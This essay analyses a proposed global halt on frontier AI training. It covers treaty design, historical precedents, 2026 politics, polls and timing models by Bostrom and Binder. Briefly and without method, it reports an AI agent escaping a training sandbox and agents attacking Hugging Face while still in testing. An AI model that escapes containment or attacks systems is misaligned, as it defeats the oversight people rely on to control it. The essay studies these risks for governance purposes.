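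The draft would shrink the overhang by banning research on better chips and letting the Council limit how many chips factories make each year. It would leave existing chips in place, and one site with 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap, in about four months. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for a superintelligence, which would make it much easier for others to step in. They kept the chips so that people could still benefit from existing AI, and they trust monitoring and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

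How the halt ends matters more than the size of the overhang. If governments raised the cap fourfold each year, training runs would grow at about their old pace, and a smaller increase would keep growth slower. Supporters of a pause argued similarly in 2023. They wanted a stopgap until lasting international rules were ready, so they were not proposing to lift every limit at once. Opponents doubted that politicians would manage an orderly end, because countries outside the pause would be catching up.

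A global treaty would leave fewer countries outside, but it could still collapse if a member withdrew or if inspectors discovered a secret project. An overhang would do the most harm in that case, because several governments would have large stocks of chips, good reason to distrust one another and no schedule for raising the cap. The jump would also be larger after a longer halt, so a treaty that broke down after fifteen years could leave people in a worse position than one that broke down after two, unless they had used the time well.

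### Who would bear the cost

Limits on AI can restrict the most careful developers more than others. If public pressure led to rules for companies that say they are building AGI, the rules would bind companies with alignment teams, while a company that called its system a productivity tool could continue. Opponents of a pause also expected companies to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by building models that have fewer weights but use them more efficiently. A cap on FLOP is harder to evade because it applies regardless of what a company calls its product or says about its plans.

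This problem is worst for voluntary limits. Miotti and Wasil note that the first responsible scaling policies allowed a company to break its own limits if it thought a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. A careful company in a race must choose between falling behind and giving up its limits. An enforced worldwide cap would remove that choice, so this objection is stronger against a voluntary slowdown or a national pause than against a treaty.

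A treaty would shift the same problem to countries. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and a country that complied would lose out to one that cheated successfully. Researchers who continued illegally would also be less careful, on average, than those who obeyed. But there would be far fewer of them, with far fewer chips, and an illegal project of a few dozen people may well be less dangerous than a legal industry of thousands.

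The treaty could also hold back safety work. Opponents of a pause expected governments to require approval for alignment experiments that might make AI more capable, slowing the work much as drug regulators slow medicine. They also argued that alignment researchers need stronger models to study. The draft treaty lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training, but officials would have to decide case by case which experiments qualified.

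### Control over everyone else

A body that decides who may use the world's AI chips would have great power, and some critics think it could lead to a permanent global tyranny. Supporters of a halt often compare AI chips with uranium, which governments already control. The critics reply that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. A chip can serve almost any purpose, so inspectors would have to look at what people do with it to tell whether that purpose is dangerous.

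The draft avoids part of this problem by concentrating on training. If slow cables can rule out a large training run, inspectors don't need to read anyone's chatbot conversations. This protection would weaken if governments also had to control how models are used, or if better methods made small groups of chips dangerous. A halt that doesn't stop research into better methods therefore becomes more intrusive the longer it lasts. Strict limits on a few thousand researchers might be needed to leave everyone else alone.

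Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a far greater risk of tyranny. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That argument should persuade someone who expects alignment to succeed, but it has much less force for someone who thinks alignment will almost certainly fail, because she expects that nobody would control a superintelligence. She has to compare the dangers of the treaty with extinction.

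Some provisions of the draft would give the critics reason to worry. The Executive Council could make amendments that bind every other member without giving them a vote. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training, chips and research for thirty days. A country that objected could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. One of the two countries in charge at the start would be a one-party state. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards, but the draft leaves most of the world with little say in how the Council uses its powers.

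How much the risk of lasting tyranny should count against a halt depends on the catastrophe estimate. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by two-thirds but add a ten-point risk of lasting tyranny, and that tyranny is as bad as extinction. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe without a halt at 90% should accept the halt, because it would lower the combined risk to 40%. Someone who puts it at 10% should refuse, because the combined risk would rise to about 13%. Some critics think a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it might involve immense suffering. The person with the 90% estimate should refuse only if tyranny were more than six times as bad as extinction.

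## Is a global halt more likely than a timely solution to alignment?

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty might well stop most dangerous training if the United States and China adopted it and kept to it. Whether they would is a political question that no one can test by experiment, so the best evidence is how people have treated other dangerous or tempting technologies and what governments and companies have done about AI so far.

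### How often people hold back

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people slow or stop valuable technologies fairly often. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators kept researchers from testing strep A vaccines in people, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Most rich countries forbid human cloning. In 1974 the biologists who had just learned to splice DNA agreed to stop certain experiments. They lifted most of the moratorium seven months later at a conference in Asilomar, California, after agreeing on safety rules.

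Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, adds in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people probably underestimate how common restraint is. The technologies people built are all around us, while an abandoned one may leave only a few files in an archive. But lists of abandoned technologies can also overstate restraint. Some of those technologies were never very tempting, so giving them up shows little about what people do when a lot is at stake.

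AI Impacts tried to address this by studying cases where the temptation was large. Jeffrey Heninger wrote up three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance to cool it) and trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Rick Korzekwa, summarizing the work in 2023, put the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but noted that it wasn't clear who could have captured it. Cooling the planet, for example, wouldn't make anyone rich. An AI company can start selling a model within weeks of finishing it, and governments expect a military advantage, so these cases make restraint in AI look easier than it is.

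Korzekwa also concluded that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. In 1974 gene splicing involved a few laboratories and no industry. AI is long past that stage. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory stopped.

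### Nuclear weapons and biological weapons

The best-known success is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programs, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Limiting the spread was easier because the material for a bomb is hard to make and inspectors can measure it, and because the superpowers pressured their allies to forgo the bomb and offered them protection in return.

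The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained countries that were behind. The five it recognized as nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. A halt on AI would have to bind the leaders first. The closer precedent is nuclear testing, which the United States, Russia and China had all stopped by 1996, although the treaty banning it never came into force. Seismographs can detect a large underground explosion from far away, which made cheating risky. The three countries had also run dozens or hundreds of tests each, and could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations. An AI halt that stopped training but allowed research would likewise leave a way to keep making progress.

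The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and was one of its three depositary governments. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. The whole weapons program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The convention had no inspectors, and a country that suspected a violation could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Boris Yeltsin admitted the program existed in 1992, after a senior scientist defected and told the British about it.

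AI resembles each of these cases in part. Large data centers are easier to find than a weapons laboratory that looks like a vaccine factory, so a cap on training has better odds than the biological ban had. Research into better methods is closer to the biological case, since forbidden and permitted work can look alike. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 partly because it thought its nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, whereas no government thinks AI is unnecessary.

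Another difference is that an AI treaty may have to be ready in two or three years. The nuclear treaty took nine years from the first UN resolution calling for one to its entry into force, and the biological weapons treaty took about six from the first British draft.

### Why a government's own estimate matters

Grace also objected to treating AI as an ordinary arms race. In such a race, each side is better off building the weapon whatever the other side does. That need not be true if what they are building would probably kill them both.

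As an illustration, suppose a country values winning the race at 100, a halt that both sides keep at 60, a rival's victory at 30 and extinction at 0. If its rival keeps the halt, cheating is worth 100 × (1 − p), where p is the risk that the resulting AI kills everyone. At a 10% risk, cheating is worth 90, so the country cheats. At 60%, it is worth 40, so the country keeps the halt out of self-interest. The break-even risk is 40%.

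A government that fears catastrophe still does better by racing if its rival is racing anyway, at least if its own program adds nothing to the danger, because it then has some chance of winning. Two such governments can therefore either halt together or race together, depending on whether each trusts the other to stop. Verification matters most in this case. Two governments without that fear will both want to cheat, so a treaty between them has to rely on penalties.

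### Calls for a halt and calls for a slowdown

By December 2026 a great many people had asked for AI to slow down, and a smaller number had asked for it to stop.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill, presented on September 23, that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders had also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause AI (NDTV, 2026). A permanent ban is stricter than what MIRI wants, since MIRI would allow development to resume once adequate safeguards existed. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent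 pause and a ban, and said it couldn't wait until 2027.

The companies have asked for something milder. In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that alignment research and society could keep up. According to an AFP report carried by Channels TV, Anthropic's conditions were that companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check. Anthropic thought this would be harder than nuclear arms control, because training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Critics in the industry and the White House answered that the company was exaggerating the risks to slow its rivals.

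In July, 1,134 staff at AI companies, including OpenAI, backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, and added that progress "will still seem fast". Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within a day. Sanders replied that people racing toward a cliff should brake instead of easing off the gas.

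The UN General Assembly opened nine days after the essay. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, described that week for the Future of Life Institute, which he runs. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, and to license the rest. The declaration had respectable support, but neither of the two countries that matter most for a halt led it, and people who want to race can also support human control.

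### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, is harder to classify. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

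OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower scores are better and a limit would set a minimum score. Developers can track the score during training and stop before it reaches the limit. But later training can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction, so a perplexity limit alone would miss some gains in capability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) notes that OpenAI would use the score alongside other tests.

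A rule that stops developers at a threshold until they meet a safety condition is close to a halt, but OpenAI's version lacks the parts that would make it one. Constantin points out that the statement doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. Altman called it "a high-level idea". The criterion for passing the first threshold is at least fairly specific, since it would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Monitoring has been getting worse.

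Amodei published his own second essay the same day, and it is more concrete on enforcement. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what Amodei wants from legislation, including independent testing, limits on recursive self-improvement and measures to control the pace of development. Under such a law, regulators could block a company's internal training as well as its product releases. The United States would have the power to halt its own companies, but the law would not commit the government to use that power, and it would not bind China.

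### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither text mentions any limits.

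The next exchange was due in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release. On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

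The one new commitment, as Bessent described it on television, was that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put it in a written statement. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the incident channel from September still lacked details when the leaders met.

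Trump's position is inconsistent. At the APEC summit that week he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow it. Yet he also told an interviewer that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On an optimistic reading, he objects to international bodies but might accept a deal between two leaders, which is roughly how the draft treaty's Executive Council would start. He had also signed an order in June giving the government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release, but that is far short of a halt.

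Trump will be president until January 2029. Colbourn's five years run out in October 2028, so if Colbourn is right about timing, a halt depends on Trump changing his mind. The Republicans' losses in the November midterms do little to change this. Congress could restrict American companies if it had the votes to override a veto, but it can't negotiate with Beijing.

### Pauses by the companies themselves

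The two companies that have argued most publicly for slowing down have also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it offline. OpenAI describes the pause as "a real competitive cost" and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards.

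On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident was behind the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors.

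Amodei explained that six weeks is a lot because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week delay therefore uses up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. If no rival delayed too, a company could do this only a few times before it lost the lead.

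These pauses are good evidence that companies will give something up for safety, which many people doubted. They are weak evidence for a global halt, because each company decided alone when to stop and restart, and neither stopped developing AI in general. The pauses might even make a halt a little less likely, if governments conclude that the companies are managing the risk themselves. Or they might make one more likely, since a company that has already paused has a strong interest in making its competitors pause too.

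### Polls and forecasts

Public support for stopping looks strong, though its size depends on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it, and only 5% favored the current fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with.

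In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked about a pause on AI research and tried to word the question more neutrally. It estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. YouGov's polls on the six-month pause around the same time had found support of 58% to 61%. Support was therefore somewhat lower with Rethink Priorities' wording, but still well above opposition. None of these questions specified what people would have to give up for a pause. Respondents who support a pause in the abstract may feel differently about one that lets China catch up or lowers the value of their pensions.

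Experts lean the same way about pace, though the survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported doesn't separate slowing from stopping.

Forecasters have written a great deal about when AI will match people but very little about whether governments will stop it, and no forecast of an enforced global halt is widely cited. A useful forecasting question would have to specify which countries must join, what they must stop, who checks compliance and by what date. One such question is "Will a treaty that caps training compute, and gives inspectors access to data centers, be in force in both the United States and China by the end of 2028?" A vaguer question about "an international AI agreement" would probably get a much higher probability, and the military understanding from Shenzhen might count as such an agreement.

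### A rough estimate

Without a forecast, we can still break a halt into steps and guess how likely each one is. The figures below are only judgments. Each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and "in time" means before anyone builds a superintelligence.

| Step | No visible disaster | After an AI disaster that kills many people |
|---|---|---|
| The US government seeks a binding halt in time | 15% | 60% |
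| China agrees | 50% | 70% |
| The halt comes into force in time | 40% | 60% |
| It is strict enough and lasts long enough | 50% | 60% |
| All four | 1.5% | 15% |

The 15% reflects both Trump's refusals and how fast opinion moved in 2026. China gets 50% because it is behind and would lose less by stopping, and because Xi speaks readily about human control. But Washington is tightening chip restrictions while it talks about cooperation. The third figure would be lower if treaties always took as long as the nuclear one, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the 1963 test ban within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis.

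The overall chance of a sufficient halt is about 6% if there is a 30% chance of such a disaster before superintelligence, and about 10% if there is a 60% chance. Doubling the first figure in the left-hand column, to reflect more optimism about the United States, would add only about one point to the total, because most of the probability comes from the right-hand column.

### Who has estimated both odds

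Almost nobody has given probabilities for both a global halt and a timely solution to alignment. Cappelen and colleagues come closest, in the examples they use to illustrate survival stories. One hypothetical person in these examples thinks alignment is more likely to succeed than a ban, and another thinks the opposite. The probabilities are meant to show how the method works, not to forecast, and those for alignment are conditional on no ban having happened.

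Other people have ranked a halt against a technical solution to alignment without giving numbers. MIRI considers a halt more likely but calls both very unlikely. Hubinger considered global stops unworkable, although his estimate of doom was about 80%. Colbourn was "reasonably optimistic" about stopping and gave alignment almost no chance. So people who put the chance of doom at 80% or more can still disagree about whether a halt is realistic.

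If a halt has a 6% chance, a timely solution is the better bet for anyone who gives it a higher chance than that. That should include Christiano, given his estimate of about 50%. For someone in MIRI's position, both chances are probably below 10%, and the uncertainty in each is larger than the gap between them. A very high estimate of catastrophe shows only that the alternative to a halt is bad, though people often take it as proof that a halt is the more realistic plan.

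### After a visible disaster

Disasters speed up international agreements, but those agreements usually don't stop the dangerous activity. The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and then to a test ban that still allowed underground testing. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention by September requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents, but most of them kept their reactors running.

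The response to the Hugging Face attack in July has followed this pattern so far. By the end of September, the US and China had a channel for reporting incidents, at least on paper, 22 countries had issued a declaration, and chief executives had published a round of essays. Five months later, no government had imposed any cap. Nobody died in the attack, so a worse incident could produce a stronger response, but a halt would require a much stronger one.

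A disaster would also change the odds of solving alignment, but it isn't obvious in which direction. It would be evidence that the problem is hard. In the earlier example, someone's 45% for alignment is the average of an 80% chance if powerful AI is easy to manage and a 10% chance if it is hard. If a disaster is three times as likely in the hard case, seeing one should lower her estimate to 27.5%. But money and talent would then pour into alignment, and companies would probably slow down for a while, and both changes would raise the estimate again.

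In this example a disaster multiplies the odds of a halt by ten and cuts the odds of alignment by more than a third, but alignment remains more likely, at 27.5% against 15%. For someone who began with 10% for alignment, a halt could become more likely. Some disasters would help neither. If terrorists used an AI system to make a pathogen, governments might decide that they needed better AI for defense, and race harder. The public would learn nothing from a disaster that someone managed to conceal, as Soviet officials did for years at Sverdlovsk.

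### Why a catastrophe estimate doesn't contain either number

An estimate of catastrophe that assumes development continues leaves out the chance of a halt. An overall estimate includes that chance, but readers can work it out only if they also know the risk with a halt and the risk without one.

The chance of solving alignment also can't be inferred from an estimate of catastrophe risk. Felix and Nora both put the risk at 90%, but he thinks working methods will probably arrive in time and she thinks they probably won't. Humanity could also survive without a solution, for instance if many AIs keep one another in check, so the remaining 10% doesn't measure the chance of solving alignment.

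The odds of a halt depend on how high governments think the risk is. In the race described above, a country keeps the halt only if its own government puts the risk above 40%. A researcher who puts it at 95% affects that decision only by persuading somebody in office. Trump told the APEC summit that AI was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements".

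## How long would a halt have to last?

A halt lowers the risk from a later superintelligence only if people use the time to reduce the danger, for example by finding better alignment methods or building institutions that can enforce them. If developers stopped for thirty years and then built the same system with the same methods, the danger would be the same. The necessary length therefore depends on how fast the work done during the halt reduces the danger.

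### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose the risk is 95% without a halt, and each year of a halt removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. If the share is 10%, the first year brings the risk down to 85.5% and the second to about 77%. After t years the risk is 95% × 0.9^t, which reaches 10% after about 21 years. If the share is 50%, the risk reaches 10% after a little over three years.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk after a five-year halt | Years until the risk is 10% | Years until the risk is 1% |
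|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | Never | Never |
| 1% | 90% | 224 | 453 |
| 5% | 74% | 44 | 89 |
| 10% | 56% | 21 | 43 |
| 50% | 3% | 3.2 | 6.6 |

Without safety progress, a halt only postpones the risk. With safety progress of 10% a year, a five-year halt would lower the risk a lot but still leave catastrophe more likely than not. The United States might gain six months by stopping alone, which would lower the risk only to about 90%.

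The starting estimate of risk hardly affects how long a halt must last. If the remaining risk falls by 10% a year, someone who starts at 99% must wait about a year longer than someone who starts at 90%. Halving the rate to 5% more than doubles the wait. Two people who both put the risk at 95% can therefore disagree by decades about how long a halt should last if they assume different rates, and nobody has measured the rate.

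Progress might also come in jumps. Suppose nothing helps until someone makes a breakthrough that cuts the risk from 95% to 10%, and the chance of that is 5% a year. After 21 years, there would still be a 34% chance of no breakthrough. A pause that ended then, with or without the breakthrough, would leave an average risk of 39%. A halt that lasted until the breakthrough would reduce the risk to 10%, but it would last 20 years on average, with a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than 45.

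A longer halt also has more time to collapse. With a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting 21 years. Progress made before a collapse would still reduce the risk. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the average risk across possible outcomes would be about 33%, far below 95% but more than three times the 10% target. That figure leaves out the compute overhang and any algorithmic progress during the halt, both of which would make a collapse more dangerous.

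### The durations that supporters give

Scher and colleagues' estimate of "potentially decades" fits a risk that falls by roughly 5% to 10% a year. Yudkowsky doubts that even 50 years would be enough, which implies slower progress. A risk that starts at 95% is still above 10% after 50 years only if it falls by less than about 4.4% a year. If he is right that people can't recognize real alignment work, the rate is close to zero, and no halt would be long enough unless something changed about the people doing the work.

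The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. They put their hope in smarter researchers, and suggest genetically engineering a small group of exceptionally intelligent people to guide the world through the transition.

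Enhanced researchers could shorten the halt. Suppose ordinary researchers reduce the remaining risk by 1% a year and enhanced ones by 10%. If it took 25 years for the enhanced children to be born, grow up and start work, the risk would then be about 74%. They would need another 19 years to reduce it to 10%, so the halt would last 44 years instead of 224. But nobody knows whether enhancement would work that well, and enhanced researchers could speed up work on more capable AI, so the halt would have to hold while they were working.

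### What waiting costs

The discussion so far has assumed that waiting does no harm. Bostrom argues that delay would lose a great many lives, because about 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse aging. At that rate, about 1.3 billion people would die during a 21-year halt, though a superintelligence could not have saved all of them. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as people often do.

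His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

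(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 98.6%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence would cure aging. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. The rule compares only launching today with never launching, so it isn't advice to launch at a 95% risk. At that risk, launching today gives the average person 70 expected years of life and never launching gives 40, but waiting would be much better than either if it could lower the risk.

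### The best time to launch

Bostrom's second model adds that possibility. As in the calculation above, safety work removes a fixed share of the risk each year. Each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, based on a life expectancy of 40 years. A short further delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of the launch by more than the chance that someone who would have lived through a successful launch dies during the delay.

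In symbols, let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1400), p₀ the starting risk and g the share of the risk that safety work removes each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately if that comes out negative. It follows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The starting risk doesn't appear in that expression. Two people who agree on the rate of safety progress should therefore launch at the same level of risk, and the one with the higher estimate only waits longer to get there.

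The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except the one for a 95% starting risk and 1% progress. The published table has 14.3 years there, the same as for 80%, which looks like a misprint because the formula gives 31.4. The second column also follows from the formula.

| Safety progress per year | Launch once the risk is | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% | Delay from 95% | Delay from 99% |
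|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast and very slow progress in reducing risk both favor an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon becomes small and more waiting adds little. When it is slow, the deaths during each extra year outweigh the reduction in risk, so people might as well accept the risk while they are alive to benefit. The best delay is longest at rates in between, but in this model it never exceeds about 32 years when the risk starts at 95%.

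For someone with a very high estimate of catastrophe, the paper is closer to a case for a halt than the case for racing that many readers took it to be. If the chance of catastrophe is 95% and progress is 10% a year, waiting 15.5 years raises the average person's life expectancy from 70 years to about 787. If she expects almost no progress, the model implies that she should launch now at 95% but never launch at 99%. Few people could justify choosing one of those estimates over the other, so the model gives her very little guidance.

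Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. A 3% yearly discount on future years of life lengthens the wait by making distant benefits worth less. Making life after a successful launch twice as good shortens the wait, and an aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens it slightly. With 10% progress, these changes hardly matter, and the delay from a 95% risk stays between 12.8 and 17.4 years. With 1% progress, discounting alone raises the delay from 31 years to 93, and with no progress it changes the answer from "launch now" to "never launch". The model is therefore least reliable when risk is very high and progress is very slow, which is how MIRI sees the world.

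### Pausing late

None of these models includes the timing of the pause. Bostrom expects safety research to go faster once researchers have the actual system, because they can test it and use it to help with the work. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. Waiting is most valuable just after a system capable of superintelligence exists and before anyone deploys it widely.

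His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach that capability quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. For someone who starts at 95%, he recommends a pause of about six years if the system exists today, and just over one year if it arrives ten years from now. If the decision-maker can also choose the arrival date, it is often best to hurry toward the capability to start the fast phase of research sooner.

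The first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk roughly in half, from 95% to about 50%. Over the next five years, the risk falls by 5% a year to about 38%, at which point the model's optimal policy is to launch. A government that followed this advice would accept more than a one-in-three chance of extinction because it judged further progress too slow to justify the deaths during a longer pause.

The advice also assumes that an undeployed system is fairly safe, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. If a superintelligence could also launch attacks during testing, the fast phase of research would be the most dangerous period. MIRI would therefore pause development before the capability exists. Someone who thinks developers could reliably contain the system for a year or two has good reason to prefer Bostrom's timing.

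He also gives reasons for keeping the late pause short. Systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make bioweapons, so more people would die during each year of waiting. Doubling the death rate would shorten his recommended pause slightly, but an early cure for aging would lengthen it a lot. If the death rate fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the six-year pause for someone starting at 95% would become about 25 years, or 41 with a lower discount rate. Medical research on aging, which doesn't require superintelligence, is therefore one way to make a long halt more bearable.

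### Counting future generations

Bostrom's figures all count only people who are alive now. He calls this a "person-affecting" perspective and leaves the alternative, which includes everyone who might be born later, for future work. The choice makes a very large difference because extinction would kill everyone alive now and also prevent every later generation from being born, which the deaths during a halt would not do.

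An earlier paper, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs the risk of launching a superintelligence against the other dangers that could destroy humanity while it waits, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety progress would raise the chance of survival no more than those dangers would lower it. The risk of waiting is therefore the yearly chance that humanity dies out, not the 2.5% chance that any one person dies.

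Suppose dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. If the AI risk starts at 95%, people should wait about 44 years, until it is just under 1%. In Bostrom's model, they would launch after 15.5 years, with the risk at 19%. If the other dangers were ten times as great, they should wait about 23 years and launch with the AI risk at around 9%. If the other dangers stayed at 0.1% a year but safety work removed only 1% of the AI risk each year, they should wait more than two centuries.

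Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, which is much lower than the risks Bostrom's calculations allow. Binder's analysis also implies that people who care only about their own survival should accept higher risks than humanity should. A safety technique that lowered the risk from 50% to 15% might therefore persuade a selfish developer to launch when everyone else would be better off waiting.

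Bostrom summarizes several other models of this kind. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even very long delays can be best from the impersonal point of view if they lower the risk of extinction. The economist Charles Jones modeled in 2024 how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off, and people in the model tolerate a much higher total risk if the AI also lengthens their lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth can make long-run survival more likely, even if it raises the danger for a while, because richer societies spend more on safety.

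Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with a risk that starts at 95% and shrinks by 10% a year, people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make extinction less likely could wait about 26 years instead of 15.5. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

### Objections to Bostrom, and his replies

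In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström names Bostrom as one of the people who most influenced his views on AI, but finds Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He is most struck that it leaves out the people who could live in the future, whose enormous number Bostrom stressed in earlier work. Bostrom can say that his figures only follow from an assumption and aren't recommendations. But Häggström thinks an author who publishes this analysis first, and leaves one that includes those people for a future that may not come, has to take responsibility for that choice.

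Häggström also objects that the models count people's well-being and mostly ignore what they want. He expects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider that people care about relatives, but he thinks the effects roughly cancel because the old want more time for their grandchildren while the young want to save their parents. This argument leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all. Häggström wouldn't require everyone on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence.

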